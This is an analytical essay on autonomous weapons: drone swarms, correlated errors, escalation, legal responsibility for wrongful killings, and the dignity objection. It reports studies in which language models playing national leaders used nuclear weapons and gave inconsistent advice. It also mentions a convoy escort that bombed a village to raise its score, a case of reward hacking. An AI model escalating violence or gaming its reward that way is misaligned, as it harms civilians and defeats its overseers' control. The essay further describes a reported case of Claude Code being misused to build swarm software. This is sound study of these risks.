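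Ukraine has gone further with coordination, though on a much smaller scale. An operator of Styx, a system from the company Swarmer, sets the mission and the area, and the drones can then divide reconnaissance and attack roles among themselves and respond to losses. Militarnyi describes groups of three, eight or even 25 drones, and judges that neither side has yet combined such coordination with large numbers of drones.

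Fink and Westlake (2026), in *NATO Drones*, write that Swarmer's software has supported more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024. They help develop such systems and want NATO to adopt them. Their figure does not show how many missions involved a real swarm. They say an operator confirms the target and makes the final decision to attack. Militarnyi says Styx can coordinate parts of an attack "without a separate human command for every decision". Both accounts can be true if people approve the targets and the software decides which drone goes where.

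Group control is also used for tasks other than attack. *Multi-drone control* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, November 2026) describes how one operator marks an area on a map and software plans collision-free routes for a group of cargo drones. The operator flies each drone by hand only in the last minutes. One battalion doubled its deliveries within a month. A mistake usually loses only a parcel, so cargo delivery is a sensible way to gain experience with group control.

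Other systems remain demonstrations. InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg article, describes a test by the American company Auterion on a farm in Maryland. The operator marked five patches on a camera image of an old tank and pressed one button. Five quadcopters then flew the last 200 metres by themselves and hit the tank with chalk bombs. A person had picked the tank, so the quadcopters were not autonomous weapons. The French company Thales had only begun flight trials of SwarmMaster by mid-2026, according to Aviation Week's *Thales Readies Drone Swarming System In Trials*.

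### When a hundred drones share one mistake

Suppose an army sends out 100 drones, each with a 1% chance of attacking the wrong object. If their errors are independent, there will be one wrong attack on average, and ten or more would be almost impossible. If all 100 run the same model and always fail together, the average is still one, but there is a 99% chance of no wrong attacks and a 1% chance of 100.

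In the middle row of the table, half of the expected errors are assumed to come from a shared failure, which has a 0.5% chance of affecting every drone at once, and the rest are assumed to be independent.

| Errors | Average wrong attacks | Chance of none | Chance of ten or more | Chance of all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 | 37% | Less than 1 in 10 million | Practically zero |
| Half shared | 1 | 60% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
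| Fully shared | 1 | 99% | 1% | 1% |

For n drones with error rate p and a correlation of ρ between any two drones' errors, the variance of the number of wrong attacks is

np(1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

With p = 0.01 and n = 100, the standard deviation rises from about 1 when ρ = 0 to about 10 when ρ = 1.

Shared errors can also make a weapon look safer than it is. An army that flew 50 missions with the fully correlated drones would have a 61% chance of seeing no mistakes. Thirty missions without a mistake would count as 30 independent trials rather than 3,000, so the error rate could still be as high as about 10%.

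Real errors lie between the two extremes. Drones see the same lorry from different angles, so even identical software will not always make the same mistake. But snowfall, an unfamiliar type of lorry or a faulty update may affect all of them. The risk of shared errors grows as more of an army's drones use the same product. *La société américaine Auterion va équiper 50 000 drones Shrike ukrainiens*, a French news report from August 2026, describes a $100 million contract to put the same terminal guidance on 50,000 Ukrainian drones. People choose those drones' targets, which limits the danger, but a flaw in how the software follows a moving target could affect all of them.

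Voting among the drones does not fix shared errors. Requiring three of 20 drones to agree reduced the risk to the farm lorry from 18% to 0.1% only because their errors were independent. If all 20 always make the same mistakes, the risk is 1% however many have to agree. Using different models would help if their developers trained them on largely different pictures, but the army would have to test each one. An easier precaution is to send one drone first and hold the others back until somebody has checked what it hit.

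Soldiers can share mistakes too, for example when a whole unit acts on one false report of a rocket launcher. But the first soldier to see children beside the supposed launcher can warn the others.

### How a clash could escalate

A shared mistake becomes more dangerous if the other side's weapons respond to it automatically. Suppose two countries patrol a disputed strait with armed drones programmed to fire only in defence.

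1. At 0 seconds, a drone from country A points a tracking radar at a fishing boat to identify it.
2. At 2 seconds, a drone from country B detects the beam. Its rules treat tracking as preparation for an attack, so it fires a missile at A's drone.
3. At 10 seconds, the missile destroys the drone. The rest of A's patrol returns fire at three of B's drones.
4. At 40 seconds, B's coastal battery, which its crew has set to protect the patrol automatically, fires at A's drones and at the ship that controls them.
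5. At four minutes, a duty officer in A's capital answers the telephone and learns that sailors are dead.

Each rule looks reasonable to the country that wrote it. The governments could still stop the clash, but only after a deadly attack that neither had ordered. If the battery needed a person's approval to fire at a ship with people on board, the clash would probably end with the loss of a few drones.

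Such an exchange grows if each shot provokes, on average, more than one shot in return. Suppose each shot leads to an average of r shots from the other side five seconds later. If r is 0.8, the exchange dies out after about five shots. If r is 1.5, the round one minute after the first will have about 130 shots. Faster weapons do not by themselves make r larger, but they leave people less time to act when it is above 1. A rule that allows only one shot in return, and none at crewed targets, keeps r low at any speed.

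There is no public record of autonomous weapons starting a conflict in this way. Machines already fight each other in Ukraine, and *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026) reports that Russian drones defeated the robots. But people had already chosen to fight that war, so the battle is poor evidence about how machines might start one. In a war game published in 2020 by RAND, an American research organisation, human players commanded forces with autonomous weapons in a Pacific crisis, and the weapons' speed led to unintended escalation. A war game can show how such escalation might happen, but it can't establish how likely it is.

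#### The comparison with flash crashes

People who worry about fast escalation often point to the stock market. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index fell by almost 1,000 points, about 9%, and recovered most of the loss within the hour. American regulators traced the fall largely to one automated order to sell $4.1 billion of futures contracts, though others dispute how much that order mattered. The selling program set its pace by the volume of trading, regardless of price. High-frequency traders' programs bought the contracts and quickly sold them on to one another. This raised the volume, so the selling program sold faster. An exchange's automatic safeguard then paused trading in the contracts for five seconds, after which their price began to recover.

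The crash shows that programs following simple rules can together produce a result that none of their owners wanted, before most people understand what is happening. Some differences would make a military clash worse. The exchange could pause every trader at once, but two hostile countries have no common operator who could stop both sides. Exchanges also cancelled thousands of the day's most extreme trades, which is impossible with missile strikes.

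Other differences make a military clash easier to contain. A trading program can place thousands of orders a second for as long as its owner has money, while a drone has to fly to its target and soon runs out of munitions. Many trading firms switched off their programs during the crash, which left fewer buyers and deepened the fall. Switching off drones has the opposite effect, because it removes some of the weapons the other side's drones are responding to.

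The comparison supports the claim that fast escalation is possible but doesn't show how likely it is. It also suggests a remedy. Each country could program its patrols to stop firing for a few minutes after a set number of shots, and governments could agree to do this. An enemy might exploit the pause, so countries would probably exempt guns that shoot down incoming missiles.

### War games played by language models

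Language models could affect an escalating clash if commanders ask them for advice or let them direct weapons. In the best-known early experiment, from 2024, Rivera and colleagues had five language models, including GPT-4, act as military and foreign-policy leaders in simulated conflicts. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five escalated at first, and most took violent or nuclear actions in rare cases. Those models are now old, but experiments from 2026 use newer ones.

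In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. In each turn, both sides announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one and informed only the side whose action had changed.

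Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times an accident escalated an already extreme choice by GPT-5.2. When one side took a nuclear-level action, which could be only a threat, the other side de-escalated 25% of the time. No model chose any of the eight listed concessions.

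GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. A fast clash also imposes deadlines, so a model that seems restrained in a test without them might not be restrained in use. But the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate their effect from that of the scenarios' other details. The experiment was also small and had no human players for comparison, and its games had winners and losers, which may have encouraged the models to play to win.

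*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used far more questions in a simpler format. It varied the countries and wording in 151 scenarios to make 9,514 prompts, and put each prompt to eight models five times. In the escalation scenarios, models could choose between no escalation, threats or use of conventional force, and threats or use of nuclear force. The models chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2% of their answers and to threaten their use in 8% to 22%, depending on the model.

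GPT-5.2 took part in both experiments, so the choice of models cannot fully explain the large difference in nuclear use. Answering a single question with five options is a very different task from a long contest against an opponent who may be bluffing, so a figure from either experiment does not measure a model's general tendency to escalate.

Inconsistency is the more useful finding for anyone who wants such a model to direct weapons. A model gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24% of them, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked only once could not know that asking again might have produced the opposite advice.

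Jensen and colleagues have no human answers for comparison either, and experts might also disagree with one another. All their prompts were in English, and the fixed options left out ordinary steps such as private talks or a request for more information. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), a study of similar games, does not try to show that models behave like human leaders. None of these experiments put a model in control of a drone, so they are better evidence about advice to governments than about the clash in the strait.

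According to Payne's summary of an earlier study, Lamparth and colleagues found in 2024 that models were significantly more aggressive than national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Commanders would learn more from repeating that comparison with current models, under time pressure, than from another contest between models.

### Fewer soldiers at risk

Autonomous weapons could also lead to more fighting when they work exactly as intended. A government that sends soldiers to attack has to expect grieving families and angry voters. Sending machines instead weakens one of the main reasons to hold back. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, note that ethicists call this a moral hazard, because lowering the risk of combat makes it more tempting to use force.

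An autonomous weapon can harm fewer civilians in each attack and still harm more over a year if it leads a government to attack more often. Suppose a government considers ten raids a year but orders only those in which it expects to lose fewer than five soldiers. Only two raids meet this limit without autonomous weapons, but all ten meet it with them. Even if each raid then harms half as many civilians, the total harm to civilians is two and a half times as great.

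One reply is that the argument applies to nearly every military invention that protects soldiers, including body armour, artillery and cruise missiles. NATO fought a 78-day air campaign over Kosovo in 1999 with crewed aircraft and lost no one to enemy fire. Remotely piloted drones already keep their pilots out of danger, so autonomy may add little. This reply is largely right about single drones. It is weaker for large numbers of drones, because an army that no longer needs a pilot for each one can attack more often with the same number of people.

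Another reply is that keeping soldiers alive is good, especially when they are defending their own country. Having robots is not why Ukraine is at war. *'We don't have infantry'* (Livingstone, 2026) describes a front line that an outnumbered Ukraine increasingly holds with machines. The failed attack by 28 ground robots would have been a disaster with 28 soldiers, although commanders might not have sent soldiers at all.

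A country that loses a machine rather than a crew can also find it easier not to retaliate. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. President Trump said he called off a retaliatory strike because killing a predicted 150 people was not proportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. If the aircraft had carried a crew, he would have faced much more pressure to attack. So uncrewed weapons may make the first use of force easier and a violent response less likely, and it is unclear which effect is larger.

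The moral hazard is probably most serious when the target has little ability to strike back. If a country has long-range missiles, a government that attacks it still puts its own cities at risk, however few soldiers it sends. The government has less to fear from a weak state or an armed group without such weapons.

### Spread

An autonomous drone needs an airframe, explosives, a camera, a computer and software. The computer is no longer a serious obstacle. The Russian drones from Zaporizhzhia had computers from Nvidia's Jetson Orin family, and Nvidia has sold a development kit from that family for $249. The Ukrainian contract with Auterion comes to $2,000 per drone, which is still cheap for a guided weapon.

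Software spreads more easily than hardware. A country that wants another tank has to build or buy one, but a trained detector is a file that people can copy or steal. Anthropic's report on misuse of its Claude models, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), describes Russian-speaking spies who broke into the email of drone-component manufacturers. They stole a complete development kit for a drone vision system and spent several days working out how the product was built.

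#### A drone swarm built with Claude

The same report describes in unusual detail an attempt to build an autonomous swarm. Anthropic says a small team in Russia, probably freelancers, began work in mid-May 2026 on small one-way attack drones that would coordinate with one another. The team used Claude Code, a programming tool, to write and test the software. The software included a memory that the drones shared, logic to keep the group working when some drones failed, and camera guidance for the final approach. A small language model on board would decide whether to attack, observe or return.

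According to Anthropic, the model could select targets, including people, and order the explosion without a human decision. The team trained its image classifier on Ukrainian combat footage and divided targets into "enemy" and "friendly". Anthropic mentions no category for civilians. If there was none, the classifier would have had to label civilians as either "enemy" or "friendly", and improving its accuracy at distinguishing those two groups would not have protected them.

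The swarm was still some way from being a weapon. The team tested it in simulation and loaded some of the code onto real circuit boards, but Anthropic reports no flight or attack. The developers said they had money from Russian state bodies, including the Ministry of Defence. Anthropic could not verify this, and believes the developers were not a state organisation. Its account comes from its own records and nobody outside the company has checked it, though Anthropic had little to gain from revealing that its safeguards had failed to stop the work.

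The case suggests that AI is speeding up skilled people more than it is turning beginners into weapons engineers. Anthropic says the people in its weapons cases already had relevant expertise and access to hardware. A group in northern Yemen used several copies of Claude to write guidance software for a rocket, but the test launch appears to have failed. However, the models are getting better at this work. In a Reuters report published by Internazionale, *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, says models were worse at optimising drone or missile software a year earlier.

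Anthropic banned the accounts in both cases. The bans stop further help from Claude but do not delete code the users had already saved. The Yemeni group had built a simulation toolkit that works offline, and a Chinese developer of electronic-warfare software was running a second model on an internal network.

#### Armed groups and repressive governments

Armed groups have different reasons from armies for wanting autonomous drones. These drones need no trained pilot and send out no radio signal that police could trace to a pilot. A group that wants to frighten a city may also care little if the drone kills the wrong people, so a model that would fail any serious military test could be good enough.

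But armed groups already have an easier option, which is to fly ordinary drones by remote control. Islamic State dropped grenades from quadcopters this way in Mosul in 2016 and 2017. A group will have little reason to add autonomy until jamming or a shortage of pilots becomes a problem. The group also needs explosives, spare parts and somewhere to practise. Dubber and Lazar similarly argue that a physical weapon that escapes control can do only limited damage because it depends on fuel, ammunition and maintenance, whereas a cyber weapon can copy itself.

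Autonomous weapons appeal to repressive governments because soldiers and police sometimes refuse to fire on their fellow citizens. In August 1991 Soviet special forces declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. A drone programmed to target anyone in the square after curfew would fire without a soldier having to decide to shoot. The government would still need technicians to prepare it and officers to launch it, but far fewer people would have to agree, and none of them would have to see the crowd.

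There is no well-documented case of a government using autonomous weapons against protesters, but some governments are already acquiring the means to find particular people. Anthropic describes a single subscriber, probably a consultant in Bamako, who used Claude to build a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. The platform covers about 25 million SIM cards, can identify people by their voices and can monitor whether people on a watch list enter a given area. It has no weapons, and connecting one would take much more work. Because the platform runs on local computers, Anthropic could ban the subscriber's account but could not switch the platform off.

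## Who answers for a wrongful killing

If a government programs drones to shoot anyone in a square after curfew, the officials who gave the order are responsible for the deaths. It is harder to say who is responsible when an army sends a drone to hunt tanks and it kills a farmer on a tractor. Nobody chose the farmer as a target, and perhaps nobody could have called off the attack. Philosophers call it a "responsibility gap" when nobody can fairly be blamed for such a death.

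### Sparrow's argument

The best-known argument that autonomous weapons create such a gap comes from the philosopher Robert Sparrow. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The AI has not mistaken them for anything else. It has a reason for killing them, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks whom to charge instead. His argument runs as follows:

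1. An army may use a weapon only if it is normally possible to hold somebody justly responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers are not responsible unless they were negligent, because a machine that learns from experience may make choices they could neither predict nor control.
3. The commander is not responsible, because orders influence the machine's choices but do not determine them.
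4. The machine is not responsible, because punishment has to make the offender suffer and a machine cannot suffer.
5. Armies should therefore not use such weapons.

Sparrow did not think the weapons of 2007 had reached this point. He compared them to long-range artillery, whose users accept the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place. He also agreed that having a human approve each attack would avoid the problem for a while, but he expected armies to abandon this practice because of the pace of combat and the vulnerability of radio links.

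### How the premises hold up

Sparrow defends the first premise partly as a matter of respect. He writes that killing people when nobody will answer for it treats them "like vermin", and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He also argues that the laws of war would lose much of their force if there were nobody to prosecute. He allows for accidents, so a few deaths for which nobody is responsible would not rule out a weapon.

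This premise is plausible, but someone can answer for a death without deserving blame for it. In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) give the example of a company that sells a useful malaria drug which makes a few patients hallucinate. The company may owe those patients compensation even if it did nothing wrong. A state could likewise explain a death and pay the family even if nobody deserved prison. That would give the relatives much of what Sparrow says they are owed, though it would probably deter less than a trial.

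Sparrow's premise about programmers is weaker. He compares them to parents whose children have left home, but developers, unlike parents, choose the training data and measure how often the system fails. A developer who cannot predict which lorry a detector will mistake for a tank may still know that it mistakes about one in 100. A developer who hides that error rate is responsible for hiding it. If the developer discloses it, Sparrow himself says that responsibility passes to those who use the weapon anyway.

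The premise about commanders depends on what "autonomous" means. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes technical autonomy from the stronger kind that philosophers treat as the basis of responsibility. A drone that matches images to a target profile has only the technical kind. It has no goals of its own, and Wood and Rebera say such machines merely "execute processes". Sparrow's aircraft differs in that it weighs the burden of keeping prisoners. The convoy escort that bombed a village to raise its score is somewhat closer to Sparrow's aircraft, but people still set its goal and wrote its reward.

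Sparrow's argument might also fail for the more advanced machine. He compares such a machine to a child soldier, who is too independent for an adult to control fully but too immature to bear the blame. Simpson and Müller reply that Joseph Kony, the leader of the Lord's Resistance Army, and the adults who helped him are clearly responsible for killings by the children whom the group abducted and armed in central Africa. Giving a weapon to someone unfit to use it is a wrong in itself, and the person who does so is responsible for what follows.

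Few people dispute the premise that a machine cannot be punished, at least for present weapons. Cogley, in *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, calls the whole argument the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection. Sparrow adds that a machine able to suffer would have moral claims of its own, so sending it to war in a soldier's place would still put someone at risk.

### One drone, two launches

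The replies to Sparrow work better for some launches than for others. Suppose a crew releases a one-way drone to attack fuel tankers supplying enemy armour. The crew chooses the category "fuel tanker" but no particular vehicle, and the drone has no radio link. It hits a milk tanker and kills the driver and two farm workers. In tests, the detector had mistaken 5% of milk tankers for fuel tankers.

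| | Tight launch | Loose launch |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 3 km of road closed to civilians | A farming district |
| Last sighting of the enemy tankers | 10 minutes before | The day before |
| Search time | 15 minutes | 3 hours |
| Milk tankers met, on average | 0.1 | 40 |
| Chance of attacking one | 0.5% | 87% |

The last row assumes that errors are independent and that the drone finds no fuel tanker first.

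#### The choice to launch

Schmitt (2013), a specialist in the law of armed conflict, argues that people can be responsible for an attack that no human controlled, because people programmed the weapon and chose to use it. Schmitt considers it an indiscriminate attack and a war crime for an operator to send a weapon that cannot tell civilians from combatants into a place where the two mix. He considers any commander who ordered the attack, or knew about it and did nothing, guilty too.

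Schmitt adds that the duty to take precautions restricts the choice of weapon. If a piloted drone could have destroyed the tankers with less danger to civilians, without losing any military advantage or seriously endangering its operator, using the autonomous one was unlawful. The duty might also have required the crew to send a reconnaissance drone first to find out where the tankers had gone.

This reply fits the loose launch well. The commander could easily have known that the drone would probably hit a milk tanker, though not which one. The ICRC says that a commander can assess all of a weapon's possible strikes in advance only under strict constraints. A commander who launches without them cannot use the weapon's unpredictability as an excuse, because the mistake was launching it without being able to make that assessment.

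After the tight launch, the same reply may leave nobody to blame. According to Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, the legal test is whether the commander used the weapon lawfully given what was known at the time. This commander closed the road, acted on a fresh sighting and accepted a 0.5% risk, which is probably reasonable.

Responsibility is hardest to assign when the commander trusted a certificate of reliability but nobody had tested the detector on milk tankers. *Warfare* finds the argument for a responsibility gap most effective when it seems unfair to blame the person who launched a machine for its unexpected action, as it might here. But Wood and Rebera point out that using an opaque system can be negligent if its users can foresee that its unpredictability is dangerous. A commander who knows that nobody understands a weapon has reason to foresee that danger, even without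 knowing how the weapon will fail.

#### Sharing responsibility in advance

Simpson and Müller divide responsibility for a weapon the way it is divided for a bridge. An authority sets a "tolerance level", meaning how reliable the bridge must be and under what conditions. Engineers build to that level, and drivers keep to the posted limits. If a seven-ton lorry brings down a bridge marked for five tons, the driver is to blame. If the builders put too much sand in the concrete, they and probably the inspector are to blame. Nobody is to blame if a sound bridge is destroyed by a flood of a kind expected once in 300 years.

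Simpson and Müller accept that, for weapons, this leaves a gap in responsibility. An authority might permit a weapon that attacks one civilian for every 100 combatants, and if everyone had done their job, nobody would be to blame for that civilian's death. They require that civilians face less risk than they would from a human army, and that the risk be as low as technology allows.

The milk-tanker deaths after the tight launch could fall into this accepted gap. After the loose launch, the commander is to blame if the permitted limits ruled out such a search, and the authority if it set no limits. So under this scheme someone can be held at fault in the worse case, provided the authority exists and does its job.

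That condition is hard to meet, because testing can seldom establish a low error rate for the places where an army will fight. Everyone involved may also blame someone else. The commander relied on the certificate, the testers had examined the drone in a desert, the developer had mentioned farm vehicles on page 90 of the manual, and the ministry had waived further trials to save time. Naming one person beforehand to sign for each of these decisions would make it harder to shift blame this way. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the states in the CCW have affirmed that accountability cannot pass to machines and that weapons must operate within a responsible human chain of command. That principle does not settle which person in the chain is responsible.

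Whether the first condition holds also depends on what the army would have done without the drone. If it would not have attacked the farming district at all, any risk the drone poses is added risk.

#### Ordinary weapons also fail

Weapons that armies already use have killed the wrong people, with nobody clearly to blame. *The Sunday Paper (Tech Ethics Edition)* (2008) reports that an automated anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers in 2007. The country's defence ministry blamed a mechanical failure. Wrongful killings can also go unprosecuted when people control the weapon. In 2015 an American gunship crew destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The US military disciplined 16 of its personnel but prosecuted none, saying they had not known they were firing on a hospital.

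*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) similarly argues that critics misunderstand the duty of distinction and overlook how militaries develop and deploy autonomous weapons. This is a fair reply for the tight launch, which resembles a careful artillery attack that goes wrong, but a poor one for the loose launch. A stray shell usually lands near where the crew aimed, whereas the drone's mistake could happen anywhere in the district, to people nobody had considered.

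### Four legal routes

Moral blame does not guarantee a conviction or compensation. Courts could deal with the milk-tanker deaths in several ways, each requiring different proof.

#### Criminal liability

Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, generally requires both intent and knowledge for a conviction. For a consequence such as a death, the accused must have meant to cause it or known that it would occur "in the ordinary course of events". The court's judges have interpreted that phrase to mean near certainty, so taking a known risk is not enough.

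The crew of the tight launch would be safe from conviction. It is less clear whether the crew of the loose launch would be. Their 87% risk of a wrong attack is high, but the defence could say that they hoped the drone would find fuel tankers first and that 87% is not near certainty. If they had launched ten such drones on separate days, the chance of no wrong attack would have been about one in a billion, and they would find it much harder to deny knowing that civilians would die.

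The statute makes it a crime to intentionally direct an attack at civilians, or to launch an attack knowing that it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm. It has no separate crime of indiscriminate attack, so the loose launch Schmitt describes does not directly match a charge at this court. Some other courts can convict on less than intent or knowledge. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness for unlawful attacks on civilians, and national military courts can often punish negligence.

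Human Rights Watch (2015) concludes that commanders and operators would be directly liable only in the rare cases where prosecutors could show intent to misuse the weapon. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) writes in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that the operators in the Zaporizhzhia strike "selected a target category, not a victim". He expects that commanders will seldom face trial when their weapons kill unforeseeably while nobody is watching.

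But choosing the category of target can itself be a crime, because deliberately attacking a civilian object is a war crime whether or not anyone dies. If the operators in Zaporizhzhia knowingly chose a civilian petrol station, a prosecutor would not have to prove that they meant to kill the three victims. The intent requirement is a bigger obstacle to prosecution in the milk-tanker case, because the crew chose a lawful category.

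#### Command responsibility

Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander is liable for crimes by forces under his or her effective control if the commander knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. Human Rights Watch observes that autonomous weapons resemble soldiers in some ways, which could make this doctrine relevant, but the doctrine requires a crime by a subordinate, and a machine cannot commit one. A commander who ignored signs that the crew had secretly programmed the drone to hit milk tankers would be liable, but if the crew committed no crime, the commander is not liable under Article 28.

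*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) identifies a further difficulty in proving that a commander who had read a weapon's specifications "should have known" what it would do. A weapon acting at machine speed may give no warning before the harm occurs, and the time between authorisation and attack lets the commander deny knowledge of the particular strike. This defence weakens after repeated incidents. If farmers have already reported two burnt milk tankers, a commander who approves another loosely constrained launch has been warned. It may then be easier to prove a direct charge of ordering the attack than a failure to supervise.

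#### State responsibility

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, so the victims' families do not need to identify a guilty individual. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof built on this by proposing "war torts", serious violations of the law of war for which the state would answer. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) explains that she proposed them because there may be no individual with the intent that criminal law requires.

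For the loose launch, the state probably breached its duty to take precautions and would owe reparation. The tight launch may have broken no rule, in which case the families have no claim under existing law. Strict liability, under which the state pays for every wrongful death regardless of fault, would entitle them to compensation. Simpson and Müller suggest that it might also reduce deaths by giving armies an incentive to be careful. If the state had to pay $1 million for each of the three victims, the expected cost would be $15,000 for the tight launch and about $2.6 million for the loose one.

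It is much harder to make a state pay compensation than to show that it should. The Democratic Republic of the Congo sued Uganda at the International Court of Justice in 1999 over an invasion and was awarded $325 million only in 2022. States sometimes pay voluntarily. After the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board, the United States agreed to pay the families of Iranian victims $61.8 million without admitting liability.

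#### Manufacturer liability

The families could also sue the company that made the drone, arguing that its detector was defective. Their case would be stronger if the company had hidden the 5% error rate than if it had printed the rate in the manual. Prosecuting the company's engineers would be harder still because, as Human Rights Watch notes, they may not have intended or even foreseen the killing.

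American law strongly protects military suppliers. Under a 1988 Supreme Court decision, a contractor is generally not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about. Relatives of people on the Iranian airliner sued the US government and the companies behind the *Vincennes*'s Aegis combat system, but an appeals court rejected the claims in 1992.

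Castellanos-Jankiewicz wants new rules to make companies liable, and criticises the draft text before the CCW for giving them no responsibility. The case for this is sensible where the company controls the training data and keeps its test results secret. But if the company were liable for every wrongful death, however the army used the drone, it would have to pay even when the army launched it too loosely, which the company had no power to prevent. The state could pay the families first, then recover the money from the company if the software was at fault.

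### Why records matter

All four routes depend on evidence, and a one-way drone destroys much of it on impact. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that when a drone flies without a communications link, nobody can verify what its sensors detected or what it targeted, even afterward. A guilty commander can therefore blame a malfunction that prosecutors cannot disprove. The lack of evidence may also prevent an innocent commander from showing that the drone stayed within its limits.

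| Record | What investigators could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Signed launch order with area, duration and target category | Who accepted the risk, and within what limits |
| Intelligence used, with the time of the last sighting | What the commander knew or should have known |
| Software version, test results and known faults | Whether the error was foreseeable |
| Flight path with times | Whether the drone stayed within its limits |
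| Images of the target, with label, score and threshold | What the software classified the victim's vehicle as |
| Link status and abort commands | Whether anyone could have stopped the attack |
| Film of the result and later reports from residents | Who died, and whether there had been earlier mistakes |

The first three records exist before launch, so an army has little excuse for not having them. The others are harder to obtain from a drone that explodes. It could carry a protected memory chip or transmit one image just before impact, though jamming might block the signal. A second drone could also film the strike. According to Schmitt, American policy in 2012 required an autonomous weapon to give its operators "traceable feedback on system status", but operators cannot receive this feedback if the drone is out of contact.

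If the army keeps an exact copy of the software, investigators can also rerun it on the image with parts covered, as Shaya did with radar pictures. This can show whether the detector was reacting to the milk tanker or to the farmyard behind it.

The army that holds the records may also prefer not to release them. Outside investigators in Zaporizhzhia recovered unencrypted drones, but others cannot count on doing so. A state could require units to deposit copies of their records with a military prosecutor or inspector outside the chain of command. This would help only where the state wants to know the truth, but it would prevent the unit that launched the drone from deleting the only copy.

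### Should a machine ever decide to kill?

Some people would object to autonomous weapons even if a commander were responsible for every death and there were a complete log of each one. They hold that a machine should never decide to kill a person, however accurate it is. Unlike the argument about false engagements, this objection applies to killing enemy soldiers who are lawful targets as well as civilians.

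The ICRC argues that handing life-and-death decisions to machines diminishes the moral agency of the people who use them and the human dignity of the people they attack. It says that only humans can "show mercy and compassion", and that machines will never have a conscience. Its blog post *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (3 December 2026) discusses the same theme and calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

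This language implies that the machine decides who dies, which is in some tension with the ICRC's legal position that a human always makes the decision to attack. The two claims are compatible if the human decides that there will be an attack and the weapon's sensors determine whom it hits. The ICRC does say that users cannot know in advance who or what an autonomous weapon will strike. On this reading, the objection is that nobody ever considered the particular person killed and judged that he or she should die.

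Unlike present detectors, a drone pilot can be moved to mercy by what he or she sees, though many pilots show none. In May 2023, a Russian soldier in a trench near Bakhmut signalled to a Ukrainian drone that he wanted to surrender. Its pilots stopped attacking, dropped a note and led him into captivity. A drone that only matched soldiers to a profile would probably have killed him.

One strong reply is that gunners do not consider their victims individually either. They may fire artillery at a map reference and never learn who was there. Simpson and Müller say only a romantic attachment to chivalry would lead anyone to call artillery unethical for that reason. A defender of the objection can answer that the gunner at least chooses a place and a moment, while the drone kills whoever matches a pattern. Sparrow thinks mines are wrong partly because nobody takes responsibility for who dies, so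 he would not accept every older weapon as a precedent.

The other strong reply to the dignity argument is that an autonomous weapon might save lives. Suppose soldiers wrongly kill ten civilians in every 1,000 attacks, while an autonomous weapon would kill six. Rejecting the weapon for the sake of dignity would then mean four more deaths. Heller, who has defended this kind of comparison with real soldiers, continues the argument in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025) against Elke Schwarz, Neil Renic and Marta Bo, who think he is too optimistic about the technology. Defenders of the dignity argument can say that some acts are wrong even when they save lives, as many people believe about torture. They would then have to explain to the families of those four civilians why the manner of killing matters more than the number of dead, but they don't have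 to yet, because nobody has shown that such a weapon would kill fewer civilians.

Simpson and Müller also expect the horror of death by robot to fade as robots become familiar, just as reluctance to use supermarket self-checkouts faded. This is their weakest point, because people can get used to things that are wrong, and the people who get used to a weapon's convenience may not be the people it is used against.

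The dignity objection is strongest against a drone that searches for human beings by their appearance, and has almost no force against a ship's gun that shoots at missiles. Tanks are a harder case, because the crew dies too, and nobody considered them as individuals any more than the drone's operators would consider a soldier on foot. Someone who wants to forbid only weapons aimed at people has to explain why it matters that the target profile describes the vehicle rather than the people inside. A practical answer is that a tank is a military object whoever is driving it, whereas a person's appearance is much weaker evidence that he or she is a lawful target. But that answer depends on the risk of error, and the dignity objection was supposed to apply even to a weapon that makes no errors.

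## Rules that restrict design and use

A treaty could usefully distinguish weapons aimed at people from weapons aimed at objects, even though this distinction does not quite match the dignity objection. Since 2021 the ICRC has asked states to ban autonomous weapons that target human beings, as well as unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those whose effects their users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain.

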